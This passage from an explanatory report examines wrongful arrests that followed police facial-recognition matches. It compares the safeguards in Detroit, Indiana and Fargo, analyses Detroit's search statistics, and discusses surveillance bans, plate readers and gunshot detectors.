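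The policy did not prevent the wrongful arrest of Beau Burgess. A man had left unpaid charges at two Universal Orlando hotels, and a body camera had filmed him receiving a trespass warning. The most detailed account is Hoodline's *Botched Face ID Over Theme Park Tab Gets Orlando Man Hauled Off* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of reporting by the television station WESH and others, so its details deserve some caution. An Orlando officer ran a still from the video through FACES, which returned several possible matches. Police put an old booking photo of Burgess in a lineup of six, and a Universal employee picked it. A sheriff's deputy from another county then arrested him in a Home Depot parking lot. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* dates the arrest to August 2025.

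Burgess's timecards recorded him at work about 70 miles away on the days in question. The man in the video wore shorts and had no visible leg tattoos, which Burgess says does not match his appearance. Prosecutors dropped both cases.

Orlando police first told a local news outlet that they had not used face recognition. An internal investigation later found that they had. According to Hoodline, it also cleared the officers of breaking any policy. That finding is plausible given the policy's wording, because the officers had also held a lineup and so had not relied "solely" on the search. They could therefore follow the policy and still have the wrong man arrested.

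Jacksonville Beach, whose police had Robert Dillon arrested, has nearly the same sentence in its policy. In Dillon's complaint, the ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably take a lineup to be the "agency's own identity determination". The department also allegedly didn't train officers adequately or have a supervisor review the warrant application. Another Florida policy, the North Miami Police Department's *FACESNXT*, lists photo lineups with interviews, fingerprints and DNA as steps an officer should take in addition to evaluating the search results. An officer couldn't tell from that list that a lineup, unlike a fingerprint, often can't clear a lookalike.

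A rule with no consequences also gives a department little reason to change after a mistake. The complaint alleges that Jacksonville Beach neither retrained its officers nor revised its policy after prosecutors dropped Dillon's case, and that it promoted the investigator to corporal about a month later. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had supplied the "93% match", allegedly changed nothing either. In March 2026 Jalil Richardson was arrested in a case where the same office had reported an "85% match" and then shown the victim a lineup. Richardson had been at work in Charlotte, about 400 miles away. If these allegations are right, the sheriff's office repeated the same sequence well over a year after prosecutors dropped the first case.

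Defendants can't point out that a search broke the rules if they never learn the search happened. Police in Gainesville, Florida, have no policy on when a report must mention a search and leave that decision to the officer, according to The Alligator (2026), a student newspaper.

Some officers do treat a match as only a lead. West Fargo had a similar rule, and its police charged nobody after their match to Angela Lipps. Such a rule can restrain one department and not another, so a city that adopts it cannot know whether it will restrain its own police.

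### Where stronger rules stop an error

Detroit, Indiana and Fargo have each gone further than Orlando. Their rules intervene at different points between the search and the arrest.

| Step | Detroit, 2024 | Indiana, 2025 | Fargo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions; examiners must reject unsuitable images | Not covered | A supervisor approves each request; only approved intelligence centers may run it |
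| Before a lineup | Independent, reliable evidence against the suspect | "Other evidence" against the suspect | Not covered |
| Before an arrest or charges | Independent evidence beyond the match and the lineup; two commanders approve in writing | Not covered | A supervisor checks for independent evidence before the case goes to a prosecutor |
| Disclosure | A report on the search goes to the prosecutor | Not covered | Officers record the search in their own reports |
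| If police break the rule | Dismissal; a federal court can also enforce the settlement | The defense can use the breach in court | No penalty stated |

The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, sets out Detroit's rules, which are part of the city's settlement with Robert Williams. The best way to judge them is to apply them to Williams's own case.

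Under the limit Detroit adopted in 2019, after the search, the police could not have run it, because shoplifting watches is not one of the listed crimes. An examiner might also have refused the image as "unsuitable", but the rules do not define that word. According to a guideline from a federal forensic standards body, quoted in Dillon's complaint, face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. The Williams image had far fewer, and a minimum like that in Detroit's policy would have left the examiner no discretion to accept it.

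If the search had gone ahead, the examiner would have had to report how many other photos of Williams were in the database and when each was taken. The detective would have known that the match was to an old license photo and that a newer one existed. The form must also warn that a result is always false when the culprit has no photo in the database. The security contractor could not have been the lineup witness, because a witness must now have seen the suspect in person. The officer showing the photos must not know which one shows the suspect, must show them one at a time, and must not mention that police used face recognition.

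One of these terms bars police from using the photo that the search returned in a lineup, so they have to find a different picture of the same person. This protects suspects less than it seems to, because the person still looks like the culprit, and that resemblance is what misled witnesses in the Notre Dame lineup experiment. The strongest protection is the rule that a supervisor must confirm, before any photo lineup, that independent and reliable evidence points to the suspect. That rule would probably have kept Porcha Woodruff's photo out of a lineup. As far as the court record shows, only her face connected her with the carjacking when police put her in the lineup.

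The order also matters legally because courts there usually treat a witness's pick as probable cause. If a rule applies after the lineup, a detective following it must question a case that a judge would probably accept.

The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and Detroit may not weaken the new protections before then. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls them the best in the nation for police who insist on using face recognition, though the ACLU would rather police not use it. Others have begun to copy them. The New Orleans Police Department's public draft, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, has almost the same ban on arresting someone based only on a match and a lineup pick.

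**Indiana** put its rule into state law, so it covers every police department there, including any with no policy of its own. The rule took effect on July 1, 2025, as part of the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). Under Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026), police who used face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup without "other evidence" to support a belief that the suspect committed the crime.

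The law does not define that evidence or require it to be independent or reliable. A detective might argue that living near the crime scene, or a second officer's comparison of the photos, is enough. The rule does not cover arrests made without a lineup. Sanford (2025), writing for the Innocence Project, which campaigned for the law, notes in *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill* that the law does not require the officer running the lineup to be unaware of who the suspect is.

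Under Indiana Code *§ 35-33-4.5-7* (2026), a defendant can use a breach to support a claim that the witness picked the wrong person. This would help someone who goes to trial, but in most of the known wrongful arrests, prosecutors dropped the charges before trial, after the person had already been in jail.

In 2026, Florida legislators proposed a tighter version in two bills, which would have required a basis for the lineup "independent of the use of facial recognition technology". Neither bill got a hearing, according to Right on Crime.

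**Fargo** wrote its policy in March 2026, after the Lipps case, and its rules closely match the errors in that case. Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) bars officers from using searches by other police departments or private companies, which would have excluded West Fargo's Clearview match. Officers are to submit all the images from an incident, so a detective should no longer send in a fake ID and leave out the bank's security footage. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor has to check that officers have taken or attempted "all practical investigative steps". The policy's examples of further evidence include bank records, the kind of evidence that eventually freed Lipps.

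The policy does less to prevent another mistake. It has no rule on lineups, so a Fargo detective could still show a witness a lookalike and offer the witness's pick as additional evidence. It also doesn't require officers to tell the judge about the search when they apply for a warrant. But it requires a monthly review that includes how each case ended, which few of the other rules do. If Fargo keeps and publishes that record, the city will be able to say how often its matches were wrong.

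### What Detroit's numbers show

Detroit is the only place with both strict rules and several years of search counts. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* gives the figures for 2021 and 2023, and BridgeDetroit gives those for 2020 and 2024. The 2025 figure is from the city's weekly report, which runs to December 28.

| Year | Face searches |
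|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 |
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

The fall from 100 to nine is the 91% drop the department reported. The department credits the stricter policy, and the timing is consistent with that. Searches were already declining before the settlement, but much more slowly.

The drop in searches does not show that each remaining search is safer. None of the wrongful arrests on the ACLU's national list came from a Detroit search after the settlement, but that would be likely even if the rules had no effect on accuracy. The 351 searches in 2020, 2021 and 2023 led to one known wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. At that rate, there would be a roughly 90% chance of seeing none from the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025.

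The share of searches that produce a lead, which is more informative, fell from 60% in 2020 to one in nine in 2025. If the true share were still 60%, the chance of a result that low would be less than 1 in 200, so something has probably changed. Examiners may have become stricter about calling a resemblance a lead, which would prevent some false matches but sometimes rule out the real culprit. They may also be working with worse images or searching smaller galleries.

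The city also publishes a count of searches that broke its policy. The Detroit Police Department reported none in 2025 and none for January to mid-October 2023, the year its officers arrested Woodruff. As in Orlando, police could arrest the wrong person without anyone breaking a rule. The count therefore shows whether officers followed the procedure, but not how many errors occurred.

Detroit has no figures on how many face searches led to an arrest or conviction, according to BridgeDetroit, and the city's reports do not show whether leads were correct. The settlement required an audit of every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a lead. Auditors had to look for independent evidence, and police had to notify prosecutors wherever the only evidence was a match, or a match and a lineup. The department told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but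 could not immediately supply a summary. The findings could provide the first estimate for any American city of how often police arrested someone on resemblance alone.

### Bans and searches by other agencies

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). The city also required its agencies to seek approval for other surveillance technology. Other cities, including Austin, Texas, also passed bans.

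A ban on facial recognition cannot prevent false matches if officers ask another agency to run the search. A Washington Post investigation, summarized in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*, found that San Francisco police had made such requests at least five times, to a regional intelligence center and the police in neighboring Daly City. None of those searches succeeded. Austin police had made 13 requests to a nearby department. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that San Francisco police later admitted to getting around the ban six times.

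Six searches in about five years is very few, and Detroit ran more than that in an average month of 2021. Judging by the recorded searches, San Francisco's ban has mostly worked, but others may have gone unrecorded. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, said, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it." An officer who has broken a ban has a strong reason to leave the search out of the report, and the defendant would then have no way to find out that the case began with software.

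The same route could, in principle, explain some of Detroit's decline, because the Michigan State Police run searches for local departments. Detroit police say their reports to the city's police commissioners include those searches. BridgeDetroit tried to check this with the state police, who asked for $1,000 to produce the records. Other approved Michigan departments can also use the state system, and the settlement does not bind them. But a department that asks Detroit for a search must first sign a formal agreement and keep to the same list of crimes.

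Approval laws have a similar weakness, since they depend on police to declare what they use. A nonprofit group's lawsuit alleges that San Francisco police failed to submit proper documents about their surveillance technology. EFF says the department also violated state law by giving agencies outside California direct access to its plate reader database. That complaint concerns privacy more than mistakes, but reporters discovered the access, as they had discovered the same department's outsourced face searches.

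### Keeping or dropping the systems

Police argue that all these restrictions have a downside, and they are right. The Michigan State Police warn on their website, as quoted by BridgeDetroit, that a ban on face recognition would mean "lengthy, inefficient, and costly investigations" and put the public at greater risk. Detroit police call the software a useful tool for identifying suspects. Detroit ran 91 fewer searches in 2025 than in 2023. At the 2020 rate, those searches would have produced about 55 more leads. Some of those leads would have pointed to people who had committed robberies or murders.

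The department does not track what became of its face-search leads, so supporters cannot count the successes any more than critics can calculate an error rate. A count of arrests, such as New York's, does not measure success because it can include wrongful arrests like that of Trevis Williams.

The benefits police claim are much better documented for plate readers. The Los Angeles audit counted 337 recovered vehicles in two months. Some of those cars would have turned up anyway, but the recoveries can at least be verified. Roseville also credits its Flock cameras with helping to solve crimes, and has kept them. Roseville's procedure for checking alerts is a better model than Orlando's sentence about leads if a city wants the benefits without the gunpoint stops.

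Los Angeles and Oak Park, Illinois, have ended their contracts with Flock. Los Angeles could still get more false alerts like those in the audit, because they came from another company's cameras. Ending the contract in Oak Park removes the source of its mistaken stops, but the village also loses the cameras' help in finding stolen cars.

Cities are also divided over gunshot detectors. Detroit's city council voted 5 to 4 in June 2026 to renew the city's system. Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024 and has since looked for a replacement. Because Chicago has no contract now, it can require a blind test before it buys and base the vendor's payment on false alarms as well as missed shots. If it relies on the vendor's accuracy figure to choose the next system, its officers will again respond to alerts without knowing how many are real.
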